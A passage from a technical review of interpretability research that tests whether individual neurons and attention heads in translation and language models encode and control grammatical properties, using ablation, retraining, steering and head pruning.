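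To rank neurons for a single label, the method sorts them by absolute weight and takes the top ones until they account for a chosen percentage of the label's total weight. To rank them for a set of labels, it lists the top neurons for every label at a small percentage, then adds new neurons as it gradually raises the percentage to 100%. Suppose neurons A, B, C and D have absolute weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 for *noun* and 2, 1, 6 and 1 for *verb*. At 50%, A is enough for nouns and C for verbs, so both go on the list. At 80%, nouns also require B, which joins the list, and verbs also require A, which is already there. D comes last. A neuron with a large weight for one label therefore ranks above a neuron with small weights for many.

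An absolute weight also depends on a neuron's scale, since a neuron with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The hidden values of an LSTM all lie between −1 and 1, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Masking and retraining the classifier

Dalvi and colleagues first tested the ranking on the classifier, without changing the translation model. In the masking test, they kept 10% of the neurons, set the rest to 0 in the test data, and ran the already trained classifier. In the retraining test, they trained a new classifier on the selected 10% alone. The lookup column in the table gives the accuracy of a method that ignores the network and assigns each word its most frequent tag. All figures are percentages.

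| Labels | Lookup | All neurons | Masked, top 10% | Masked, bottom 10% | Retrained, top 10% | Retrained, bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| French parts of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| German parts of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
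| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 73.5 | 65.8 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 21.8 | 15.7 | 79.3 | 75.4 |

For English parts of speech, the masked classifier reaches 69.8% accuracy with only the top neurons and 15.8% with only the bottom ones. Much of this gap follows from how the neurons are ranked. The bottom neurons are those with classifier weights near 0, so when only they remain, every label gets almost the same score for any word. The classifier barely uses these neurons, but they may still contain part-of-speech information.

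Retraining shows that the bottom neurons also carry part-of-speech information. A new classifier, which can give these neurons large weights, predicts the correct tag from them 80.6% of the time. The first classifier evidently gave them small weights because the same information was easier to extract from the top neurons. The top 10% still do better, at 89.1%, so the information is spread over the whole encoder but concentrated more in some neurons. For German morphology, the difference between the top and bottom neurons after retraining is only 3.9 points.

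These figures are less impressive when compared with the lookup column. Word identity alone is enough to tag 91.6% of English words correctly, and the full encoder adds only 1.9 points. For French morphology, the classifier does worse than the lookup. Any 200 neurons that help to distinguish one word from another will also help to distinguish nouns from verbs, so much of the 80.6% could come from word identity rather than from a separate record of grammar. Dalvi and colleagues did not retrain on 200 random neurons, which would have shown how much better the top-ranked neurons do than a random sample.

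Dalvi and colleagues ran the same tests on LSTM language models. Averaged over the three part-of-speech tasks and the semantic one, the retrained classifier did 12.8 points better with the top 10% of neurons than with the bottom 10% in the translation models, and 25.5 points better in the language models. Translation models may spread information more evenly, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that the difference could also arise because their translation models process a sentence in both directions and their language models in only one.

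Ablation with and without retraining can give different results in Transformers too. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studied neurons for the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that performs the action. It distinguishes neurons necessary for learning the role, tested by retraining after the ablation, from neurons necessary for using role information already present, tested without retraining. In the test without retraining, zeroing the agent neurons lowered the score of a question-answering component by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small and by 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium. The researchers had trained this component on top of the frozen model, so the score partly reflects what the component had learned to rely on.

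### Focused and distributed properties

Dalvi and colleagues measured how many neurons a property takes by counting those that make up the first 25% of its label's total weight. Months of the year took a couple of neurons. Sentence-final punctuation, question adverbs such as *when* and *where*, and German postpositions each took fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, and names of locations were also widely distributed. The researchers call properties that take few neurons focused and those that take many distributed. They observe that this division follows the linguistic distinction between closed classes, which have a small fixed membership, and open classes, which keep gaining new words.

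This pattern probably has as much to do with the labels as with the translator. There are only twelve months, and they occur in similar contexts, so a classifier needs few clues to recognise them. There are thousands of verbs, and they have less in common, so a classifier has to combine many partial clues. The counts also depend on λ₁ and the 25% threshold. They suggest which properties a few neurons can identify, but they don't measure how many neurons the translator devotes to each property.

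Single neurons can nevertheless be very specific. In the English–French translator, the words that most strongly activate neuron 1925 are nearly all months, though *presidential* is among the top ten. Neuron 1960 responds to *no*, *not*, *nothing* and *neither*, but also to *whether* and *appeal*. Neuron 1590 responds to numbers. Neuron 1902 has strongly positive activations for present-tense third-person verbs and strongly negative ones for past-tense verbs.

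Related categories share some of their neurons. The top neurons for ordinary, comparative and superlative adjectives include a common set, while comparatives and superlatives also have some neurons of their own. Several neurons that the morphological classifier used for particular future-tense forms, such as third person singular and third person plural, correspond to one neuron that the part-of-speech classifier used for the future tense in general. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the network represents a hierarchy of properties and distributes its neurons accordingly. However, the overlap is between lists of classifier weights. The evidence would be much stronger if removing the common adjective neurons damaged every kind of adjective while removing the comparative neurons damaged only comparatives, but they did not try this.

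### Removing grammar neurons from the translator

Dalvi and colleagues ran only one test on the translator itself. They set encoder neurons of an English–French model to 0 in the order of the part-of-speech ranking, then in the order of the semantic ranking, and the semantic order did slightly more damage. As already mentioned, ablating grammar neurons did less damage than ablating from the top of the cross-model ranking and more than ablating from its bottom.

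The translator therefore depends to some extent on the neurons that a grammar classifier picks out. It depends more on the neurons at the top of the cross-model ranking, which is unsurprising because many of them track position, a property that does little to separate nouns from verbs. This experiment also lacked a random group of the same size for comparison, so it cannot show that the grammar neurons matter more than randomly chosen ones.

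It also leaves open whether verb neurons are needed for verbs, because the only measure was BLEU. Counting errors by type would not have settled this, because the ranking mixes the top neurons for every tag. Ablating its first 50 entries removes neurons for nouns, verbs and punctuation together. A selective test would remove only the verb neurons and compare the damage to verbs with the damage to nouns, then do the same with only the noun neurons. If removing each group mainly harmed its own category, this would be evidence for something like a verb module and a noun module. A general loss of quality would be compatible with neurons that simply help to identify words.

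### Decodable information and used information

Grammatical labels are especially likely to be decodable even when the model doesn't use them. Any vector that identifies the word *the* is enough to recover the label *article*, because the label follows from the word. But the decoder may translate *the* correctly without any later computation that depends on its being an article.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out a further problem with tests such as masking and retraining. Researchers usually rank neurons with a classifier and then judge the ranking by the same classifier's accuracy on the top neurons. High accuracy may then mean that the ranking is good, or only that the classifier is good.

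To separate the two, they paired each ranking with classifiers other than its own. They studied three layers of multilingual BERT, where a neuron is one of the 768 numbers in a layer's output, across nine languages and thirteen grammatical attributes such as number and gender. One ranking came from a slightly modified version of Dalvi and colleagues' linear method. Another came from a classifier that assumes each neuron's values follow a bell curve. The third used no classifier and sorted neurons by how much their average value differs between labels. The experiments also included each ranking in reverse and a random order.

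In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. The other combinations produced odd results. In some, once the groups were large enough, the bell-curve classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons. In others, the bell-curve classifier fitted the data so badly that the linear one did better even with a reversed ranking. When groups were small, the linear classifier also did better with the bell-curve ranking than with its own. Comparing only the final accuracies would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which neurons carry the information.

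One cause is memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov measured it with a control task, in which every word gets an arbitrary label that the classifier can learn only by remembering the word. They subtracted accuracy on this task from accuracy on the real one. The bell-curve classifier memorised more than the linear one, and in most of the part-of-speech experiments it won with poor neurons. Memorisation helps with parts of speech because many common function words have fixed labels. The 91.6% lookup score suggests the same weakness in the translation experiments, though Dalvi and colleagues used the linear classifier, which was less affected. Within a single classifier, a ranking usually did better than its reverse, so the rankings do contain information about where a property is easiest to find. But they are not a reliable guide to what the model uses. When Antverg and Belinkov changed the selected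 neurons instead of classifying with them, the neurons chosen by the ranking that involved no classifier had the greatest effect on the output.

More recent multilingual models show the same gap. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that structural properties of languages become easier to decode in deeper layers, but its interventions did not isolate any small set of neurons whose manipulation selectively disrupted those properties. The neurons that mattered most for generating text were those whose activity stayed stable when the script or word order changed.

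### Tests of selective damage in language models

Later tests of grammar neurons in language models come closer to the comparison of verbs with nouns, although the experiments described here did not score translations. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, gave Llama-3-8B incomplete sentences whose next word had to be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Their neurons are the values in one branch of the gated feed-forward layer, before the layer multiplies the two branches. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the prediction and selected the 5,228 of 458,752 neurons (1.1%) whose importance differed significantly between the four categories. Disabling these neurons changed the category of the predicted word in 59.2% of the adjective cases, 46.3% of the verb cases, 37% of the adverb cases and 22.3% of the noun cases. Disabling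 the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in 0.85% to 4.9% of cases.

The difference from this random control is large, and the translation experiment had no such control. But Saki Norouzi and colleagues appear to have disabled the neurons for all four categories at once, so the figures cannot establish that the verb neurons matter more for verbs than for nouns. The selection also favours neurons with a strong influence on the next word, and removing those would probably disturb many predictions unrelated to grammar.

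*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested word meaning with the right comparison, between neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as the financial and riverside meanings of *bank*, and neurons that do not. Removing the neurons for the financial sense made the model worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions but did not affect its predictions for sentences about river banks. The intact model chose the right sense 73% of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, and removing the other neurons lowered it by less than 1. If guessing would be right half the time, 8 points is about a third of the model's accuracy above chance, so these neurons are selective and partly necessary, but much of the ability must lie elsewhere.

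A narrow grammar rule may depend on even fewer neurons. Shilov and colleagues also removed all 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the six layers that contain their group for words after *an*, except four that are always active. The median KL divergence was 3.15, less than the 4.99 from removing only the group's six neurons. The other neurons in those layers seem to contribute very little to this rule.

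*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) used the two-way design to compare rules that depend on phrase structure, as in natural languages, with artificial rules that depend only on word order. Removing the top 1% of neurons for one type of rule damaged judgements about that type more than removing the top 1% for the other type did. The exceptions were mainly in smaller models and in Japanese, which is less frequent than English in the training data.

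The separation is clearest between language as a whole and other abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons with the greatest estimated influence on each of 46 tasks in six models. Removing the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Models that lost language neurons largely kept their ability to reason but made errors of syntax and word form. Models that lost the neurons for physical reasoning reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Because each removal damaged a different ability, the results are hard to explain by one task being more fragile than the other.

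*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that disturbing a small group of neurons with unusually distributed values also harmed grammar more than other abilities, on average over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a control, the researchers ran a broader ablation that raised the model's general prediction error by the same amount. This did more harm to performance on the non-grammatical tests, so the grammatical losses were not just a by-product of a generally worse model. The selectivity varied between models, and in Qwen3 8B the targeted disturbance considerably reduced performance on both kinds of test.

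The boundaries within grammar are much less clear. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven language models for the neurons that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, for each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. A neuron here is one entry of a layer's output. They selected the top 1% using half of the sentence pairs, set those neurons to 0, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they ablated random neurons. Targeted ablation also did more harm than random ablation when they used mean replacement instead of zeroing. The average drop ranged from 20.91% in Gemma to 0.76% in DeepSeek, where the effect was inconsistent.

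The neurons for different kinds of agreement overlapped. Subject–verb agreement (*she sings*), determiner–noun agreement (*these books*) and agreement of reflexive pronouns (*she saw herself*) shared 15% to 23% of their top neurons with one another and 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Two random selections would share about 1%. Any module here would serve agreement in general rather than each rule separately, and would still share some neurons with the rest of grammar. However, these overlaps were measured by comparing the selected neurons, not by ablating the neurons for one phenomenon and testing another.

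Few groups qualify as selective under stricter criteria. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) examined 13 phenomena and required an ablation to have a clear effect, leave well-formed sentences unaffected, and affect ungrammatical ones more. In GPT-2, many phenomena met the first requirement, but only one met all three. The paper concludes that the models contain information about grammatical violations, but that this information cannot be cleanly separated from general information about the sentence.

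Which neurons respond to grammar can also depend on the context. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained small bilingual models on English and one of 15 other languages, and located grammar neurons by comparing grammatical with ungrammatical English sentences. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers, around layers 5 to 7. When a translation into the other language preceded the English sentence, the largest concentration moved to layers 10 and 11. Ablating the neurons located with English sentences alone would therefore miss many that respond to grammar when a translation is also present, as it normally is when a language model translates.

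## Changing tense, number and gender by setting neurons

Bau and colleagues also tried changing the values of neurons in the LSTM translators whose neurons they had ranked and erased, for example by giving a tense neuron the value it has for the other tense. Most of their figures come from an English–Spanish model. Their practical motive was to control gender in translations. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean either *he* or *she*, but in 2018 Google Translate produced "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse" from Turkish sentences that did not specify gender. If setting a few neurons could control gender, a system that knew the correct gender from another source could produce it.

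### The procedure

The experiment had six steps, shown here for changing past to present in Spanish:

1. Tag the English sentences of the development set and their Spanish translations automatically for tense.
2. Link each English word to the Spanish word that translates it, using an alignment program trained on 2 million sentences of United Nations data.
3. For every encoder neuron, fit bell curves to its values on the English words and use them to guess the tense of the linked Spanish words. Rank the neurons by how well they do.
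4. Let the encoder process the sentence as usual. Then, on each English verb in the past tense, overwrite the best neuron (or the best few) with a new value α.
5. Run the decoder on the altered vectors.
6. Tag the new translation and align it with the English sentence. Count a success if the verb now corresponds to a Spanish word in the present tense.

Step 3 uses the tense of the Spanish word because the aim is to control the Spanish output. Gender must also come from the Spanish word, since English nouns have no grammatical gender.

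The new value depends on two averages of the neuron:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Both the preprint and the published paper define μ₁ as the neuron's mean for the property to change *from* and μ₂ as its mean for the property to change *to*, and both print the same minus sign. As written, a positive β moves the neuron away from the target mean. Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 for past verbs and 0.4 for present ones. Changing past to present with β = 1 sets the neuron to −1.2, further from the present-tense average. The formula reaches 0.4 at β = −1 and overshoots to 1.2 at β = −2. Either β was negative in practice or the definition swaps the two means, in which case β = 0 gives the target average and positive values overshoot it. This ambiguity doesn't affect the results, because Bau and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the ones that worked best.

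### Success rates

Tense was the easiest property to change. Setting only the single most predictive neuron gave these results:

| Change attempted | Verbs | Now past | Now present | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1,225 | 85 (7%) | 820 (67%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) |
| Present to past | 3,235 | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) |

BLEU fell by about 2 points at the setting with the best success rate. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the reference translations keep the original tense, so even a correct change of tense counts as an error.

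Only 7% or 8% of the verbs kept their original tense, but the last column, which counts verbs that no longer correspond to any tensed word, is hard to interpret. Bau and colleagues regard these as partial successes because the original tense has disappeared, but some could equally be damaged translations. Others may be unrelated to the intervention, since translators often turn an English verb into a Spanish noun or infinitive anyway. The table does not include the same count for unmodified translations, and Bau and colleagues did not try setting random neurons to similar values.

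Number and gender were harder to change. Success rates peaked at 37% for number and 21% for gender, both with the top five neurons set, and setting more did not help. Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense. That would explain why one neuron is not enough, but not why setting ten or twenty worked no better than setting five. One possible reason is that overwriting a neuron also deletes anything else it encodes about the word, so each additional neuron does some harm.

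Gender is also difficult to change for a reason that does not depend on the network. A Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender, so the decoder can produce a masculine translation of *parties* only by choosing a different noun. If no suitable noun exists, the attempt will fail even if the neurons control gender perfectly.

How well a neuron detects a property is also a poor guide to how easily that property can be changed. In the preprint, the best plural neuron of the English–Spanish model detects English plural nouns with an F1 score of 0.87, while a top tense neuron of an English–Arabic model scores only 0.56 for tense. Yet the success rate was higher for changing tense than for changing number. The F1 scores come from different models and concern English words rather than their translations.

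### Two sentences and their translations

The following table shows how the model translated "The interested *parties*" when Bau and colleagues set one number neuron on the word *parties*. The neuron is normally negative for plural nouns and positive for singular ones.

| Value | Spanish translation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Las partes interesadas | Plural |
| −1 | abiertas particulares | Plural |
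| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | Plural |
| −0.25 to 0 | Las partes interesadas | Plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | Singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | Singular |
| 0.5 and 1 | Gran útil | Singular |

At 0.125 the phrase becomes a correct singular. The article and the adjective change along with the noun, although the intervention modified only the vector for *parties*. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which has learned to produce Spanish phrases that agree. At higher values the number stays correct but the translation stops making sense. *Gran útil* means something like "great useful", yet a measure that checked only number would count it as a success. At the negative end, the plural phrase likewise turns into the plural forms of "open" and "particular".

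Setting a different neuron changed the feminine *Las partes* to the masculine *Los partidos*, which normally refers to political parties. In the translation of "Questions relating to information", setting a neuron to −1 replaced the feminine *Cuestiones* with the masculine *Temas*. In both cases, the decoder switched to another noun.

For tense, the test sentence was "The committee *supported* the efforts of the authorities", translated into five languages:

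| Language | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10 | Past becomes present, and "the efforts" becomes "the efforts that the authorities invest" |
| French | −20 | *a appuyé* becomes *appuie* |
| Spanish | −3 | *apoyó* becomes *apoyaba* (imperfect, also a past tense) |
| Spanish | 0 | *apoyó* becomes *apoya* |
| Russian | −1 | Past becomes present |
| Chinese | −50 | An untensed verb gains a marker of ongoing action, as in "is supporting" |

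The tense neuron in the English–Arabic model is positive for the present tense. Its closest counterparts in the French, Russian and Chinese models correlate negatively with it. Consistent with this, setting them to negative values produced the present tense. This is good evidence that the neurons have the same function in different networks.

The sizes of the values are less reassuring, because an LSTM's hidden values lie between −1 and 1 and the encoder could never have produced 10, −20 or −50. Bau and colleagues point out that the large value for Chinese fits a language that rarely marks tense. Such values can show how the decoder reacts to extreme inputs, which it never receives in ordinary translation.

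Two rows of these tables are in effect ablations, because they set a neuron to 0. Zeroing the number neuron left *Las partes interesadas* unchanged. Zeroing the Spanish tense neuron turned the past tense into the present, as one would expect if the decoder needed that neuron to detect the past. Bau and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples can't establish how often either outcome occurs.

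### Shifting and ablating the same neurons

Antverg and Belinkov compared the two interventions systematically, although in multilingual BERT, which is not a translation model. They call shifting "translation", in the geometric sense of moving a point, but this report uses *shifting* to avoid confusion with machine translation.

BERT can predict a word for every position in a sentence, and when it receives the full sentence it normally returns the same words. Antverg and Belinkov altered the vector of every word that has the property in question at layer 2, 7 or 12, let the later layers finish, and compared the new predictions with the original words. A neuron is again one of the 768 numbers in a layer's output. They zeroed the top k neurons in a ranking, or shifted them by

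hᵢ′ = hᵢ + αᵢ (mean of neuron i for the new value − mean of neuron i for the old value)

where "value" means, for example, feminine or masculine. The coefficient αᵢ is largest for the neuron at the top of the ranking and falls to 0 for the last one. They tried maximum coefficients from 1 to 12 and chose 8, because higher ones changed the property more often but also caused more unrelated errors. Unlike the method of Bau and colleagues, this one adds to the existing value, so the neuron still varies from word to word.

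The error rate is the share of words that come out differently. A second figure is the share of words that keep the right dictionary form but have the wrong value of the property. When the property is tense, changing *makes* to *made* counts toward both figures, whereas changing it to *prepared* counts only as an error. The difference between the two figures measures the side effects.

Shifting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, as ranked by the method that uses no classifier, produced errors in 49% of cases. In 37% of cases the word was right but had the wrong gender, and in 12% there was some other error. Zeroing the same neurons produced errors in 1% of cases and a wrong gender in 0%.

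Zeroing even much larger groups had little effect. In most of the combinations they tested, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, more than half, or 200 to 300 in layer 7 or 12, without raising the error rate. Errors became frequent after they had zeroed 600 to 700 neurons, but most of the wrong predictions were then meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking changed the property more often than zeroing from the top.

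The controls for shifting came out much better. Across all combinations, shifting the top neurons changed the output more than shifting random ones, and shifting neurons from the bottom of a ranking did not change it at all. Shifting random neurons sometimes raised the error rate slightly. The effect therefore depends on which neurons are shifted and is more than a general reaction to disturbance.

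This table gives the success rates at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets. The neurons again come from the ranking that uses no classifier.

| Property | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 38% (30) | 34% (30) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish tense | 27% (60) | 20% (60) | 33% (60) |
| French tense | 13% (70) | 8% (70) | 15% (90) |
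| English number | 6% (90) | 11% (50) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 35% (60) | 25% (30) | 40% (80) |
| French number | 25% (60) | 20% (30) | 33% (120) |
| Spanish gender | 37% (50) | 33% (30) | 35% (60) |
| French gender | 22% (60) | 17% (30) | 20% (60) |

Tense is easier to change than number in English but harder in Spanish and French, and Spanish gender is as easy as Spanish number. So the order Bau and colleagues found, with tense easiest and gender hardest, does not hold in general. Gender is probably easier to change here because many of the words are adjectives and articles, which have masculine and feminine forms.

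The results also depend on the model. In a BERT model trained only on French, shifting 10 neurons in layer 2 changed grammatical number in 51% of cases, compared with 25% for 60 neurons in the multilingual model. Antverg and Belinkov believe that models for one language do better because they are simpler and have smaller vocabularies.

### Why the two interventions disagree

Redundancy explains much of the difference. Suppose ten neurons each stand at −1 for a masculine word and at 1 for a feminine one, and the next layer treats the word as feminine if their sum is above 0. For a masculine word, the interventions give:

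| Intervention | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | Masculine |
| Zero five neurons | −5 | Masculine |
| Zero nine neurons | −1 | Masculine |
| Move six neurons to the feminine average | 2 | Feminine |
| Move one neuron by 8 times the difference between averages | 6 | Feminine |

Shifting a single neuron from −1 to 15 reverses the result, because it then outweighs the other nine. A real network isn't a simple sum, and later layers rescale their inputs, which limits the effect of extreme values. But the same reasoning explains how removing 50 neurons can make no difference while shifting them makes a large one.

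The effect of zeroing a neuron also depends on what 0 represents. In the example, 0 lies halfway between the two genders, so a zeroed neuron provides no evidence either way. Zeroing it will turn a masculine word into a feminine one only if the network defaults to feminine when it has no evidence. The Spanish tense neuron may be a similar case, if the decoder defaults to the present tense when the signal for the past disappears.

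### Influence without necessity

A successful shift shows that later parts of the network respond to a neuron, and in which direction, but not that the network needs the neuron. In the example above, shifting any one neuron changes the gender, but the network would identify gender equally well without it. The BERT neurons described in the first section are a real case. They could change whether a text was classified as machine-written, but were mostly not necessary for that classification.

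A large shift is weaker evidence that a neuron matters in ordinary use than a small shift within the neuron's normal range. Even if a neuron normally contributes very little to tense, multiplying its signal by 8 or setting it to −20 may be enough to override everything else. The number neuron that changed "parties" at 0.125 provides the stronger kind of evidence, at least in one sentence. Even then, the result only means that the neuron can override the remaining evidence when the two conflict. The remaining evidence might be enough if the neuron were absent.

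A failed shift also doesn't show that a neuron is unnecessary. If the decoder needs two neurons together, like the AND gate in the first section, shifting one alone will do nothing even though both are necessary. So those five neurons could still be necessary for gender, despite the 21% success rate.

Bau and colleagues could have used the published translation models to test directly whether the tense neuron is necessary, by replacing its activation with its average on every verb and counting how many verbs came out in the wrong tense. They could also have counted errors of number and gender, and repeated the test with random neurons. But they measured the effect of erasing neurons only with BLEU, and reported tense errors only for shifting activations, so their results don't show whether erasing the tense neuron causes tense errors.

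### Steering grammar in recent language models

Researchers now usually steer directions instead of single neurons, both for grammar and for the choice of output language. In work on translation itself, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse features. To find them, they trained a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a vector x from the middle layer of a language model as

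x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ

where b is a constant, each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and only a few of the coefficients fᵢ differ from 0 for any given word. Each direction is a sparse feature and may involve every neuron in the vector. Their reason for avoiding neurons was that an intervention on a neuron often affects unrelated concepts too.

They trained these networks for Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They then trained probes for grammatical properties in each language and found the 32 features with the greatest influence on each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Antverg and Belinkov had found a similar overlap among neurons. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, 70 of the top 100 neurons for number were the same in Spanish and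 French, compared with 13 expected by chance.

Brinkmann and colleagues ran the translation experiment in English, French, German and Turkish, using pairs of sentences that differ in only one property. While the model translated, they fixed a feature, such as the one for plural, well above or below its usual value. They report that this changed tense, number or gender precisely, with few side effects. Some side effects would not be surprising, because different grammatical values share features. On average, two values shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%.

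Their study also includes an ablation. Removing all the features that at least two languages share lowered the average performance of the Llama probes to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. These results show that the probes depend on the features, but not whether the model can still translate a plural without them.

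Steering also becomes harder when the context fixes the property. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense and aspect (such as simple or progressive) in English text from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed one direction for each tense and aspect and added it to the residual stream at one layer for every generated word, searching all layers and several strengths for the best setting. When the model was free to write any sentence, the steered tense appeared in 94% and 96% of outputs that were not garbled, and the steered aspect in 66% and 51%. In the other tasks, the model saw a few examples and then had to repeat a sentence or change its tense or aspect. Success rates there ranged from 18%, for aspect in both models, to 73%, for tense in Qwen. Poorly chosen layers or strengths caused topic changes and degenerate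 text.

Ordinary translation resembles the harder tasks, because the source sentence fixes the tense and the model can refer back to it at every word. One would expect the drop from over 90% to 73% or less if the shift has to override evidence from elsewhere in the input. The drop suggests that the steered direction is only one of the ways tense information reaches the output.

In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) steered gender by switching neurons off. They looked for feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that are more active for masculine, feminine or gender-neutral English sentences, and found most of them in the first one to three layers. They then had the models rewrite a sentence in, for example, its feminine form with the masculine and neutral neurons off. Their method controlled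 gender more precisely than two existing ways of choosing neurons, with fewer words of the wrong gender and stable quality.

This design is close to a test of necessity because it switches neurons off instead of inserting artificial values. However, the prompt already asks for the feminine, so the main comparison tests whether switching off the masculine neurons prevents unwanted masculine words. To test whether those neurons are necessary, one would ask for a masculine sentence with them switched off and check whether the model can still write one.

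## Removing attention heads from Transformer translators

In the experiments described so far, researchers first had to work out which neurons belong together. The Transformer's design already divides each attention layer into groups, called heads, that compute separately.

### Groups separated by design

For each word, a head computes three short vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of word t with the key of every word s, turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights:

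a(t, s) = softmax over s of (qₜ · kₛ / √d)

zₜ = Σₛ a(t, s) vₛ

where d is the length of the query. In the standard translator a word's vector has 512 numbers and each attention layer has eight heads, so each head's output z has 64. In this section a neuron is one of those 64 numbers. An output matrix O then converts them back to 512, and the layer adds up the results of all its heads:

layer output = Σₕ Oₕ zₕ

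Each head has its own weights for each of these steps, and no head receives the output of another head in the same layer. Zeroing a head therefore deletes one term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. This separation makes a head a natural candidate for a module, but it holds only within a layer, because all heads add their output to the same residual stream. The design also does not prevent two heads from learning the same function.

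A Transformer translator has three kinds of attention. In encoder self-attention, source words draw on other source words. In decoder self-attention, output words draw on earlier output words, and in encoder–decoder attention they draw on the source. The standard model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with 48 heads for each kind of attention.

### What the encoder's heads attend to

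In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from the WMT translation competitions. They trained another English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of subtitles.

Layer-wise relevance propagation gave each encoder head a relevance score. It starts with the score of the word the decoder is about to produce and passes it backwards through the network. At each step, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. If one neuron contributes 4 and another contributes 1, they receive 80% and 20% of the relevance. A head's relevance is the total for its neurons, averaged over all output words. In each layer, a few heads scored much higher than the others.

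Voita and colleagues then looked at where the important heads direct their attention, and found three roles:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the previous word, or to the next word, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head links words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, and does so at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common distance between them.
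- A rare-word head, found in the first layer of every model, points to the least frequent words. In the subtitle model it picked one of the two rarest words in 83% of sentences that contained a word outside the 500 most common.

The evidence that some heads track syntax is stronger for some relations and models than for others. In the subtitle model, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, against 45% for the distance rule. In the WMT model, the figures were 45% and 35%. For adjectives and their nouns, the best heads in the subtitle model scored 81%, against 80% for the distance rule, so they may only be tracking distance. Several heads also seemed to track the same relation.

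### Pruning heads with learned gates

Relevance scores are not interventions, so Voita and colleagues also removed heads. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate g, a single number that does not depend on the sentence, and continued training the finished model with a penalty on open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ Σₕ P(gₕ ≠ 0)

Voita and colleagues penalised the probability that each gate is open, because gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count of open gates. During training, each gate takes random values between 0 and 1, and can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Almost all gates ended up permanently open or closed, and a larger penalty weight λ closed more of them. The researchers froze the decoder while pruning the encoder so that the decoder could not take over the functions of the removed heads.

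The English–Russian WMT model lost only 0.15 BLEU points when 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed, and the subtitle model lost 0.25 points with only four heads left. When the subtitle model had 17 heads left, every role still had at least one head, so Voita and colleagues conclude that the specialised heads are the most important. With fewer heads, some of the remaining ones took over functions from those removed. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well.

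They also pruned all three kinds of attention together, and compared the results with models that had the same few heads from the beginning of training. On the English–Russian WMT data, the full model with its 144 heads had a BLEU score of 29.6, and the smaller models scored as follows:

| Heads left in total | Of these, in the encoder | Trained from scratch | Pruned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
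| 75 | 14 | 29.47 | 29.62 |
| 58 | 12 | 28.95 | 29.36 |
| 26 | 5 | 28.41 | 28.90 |

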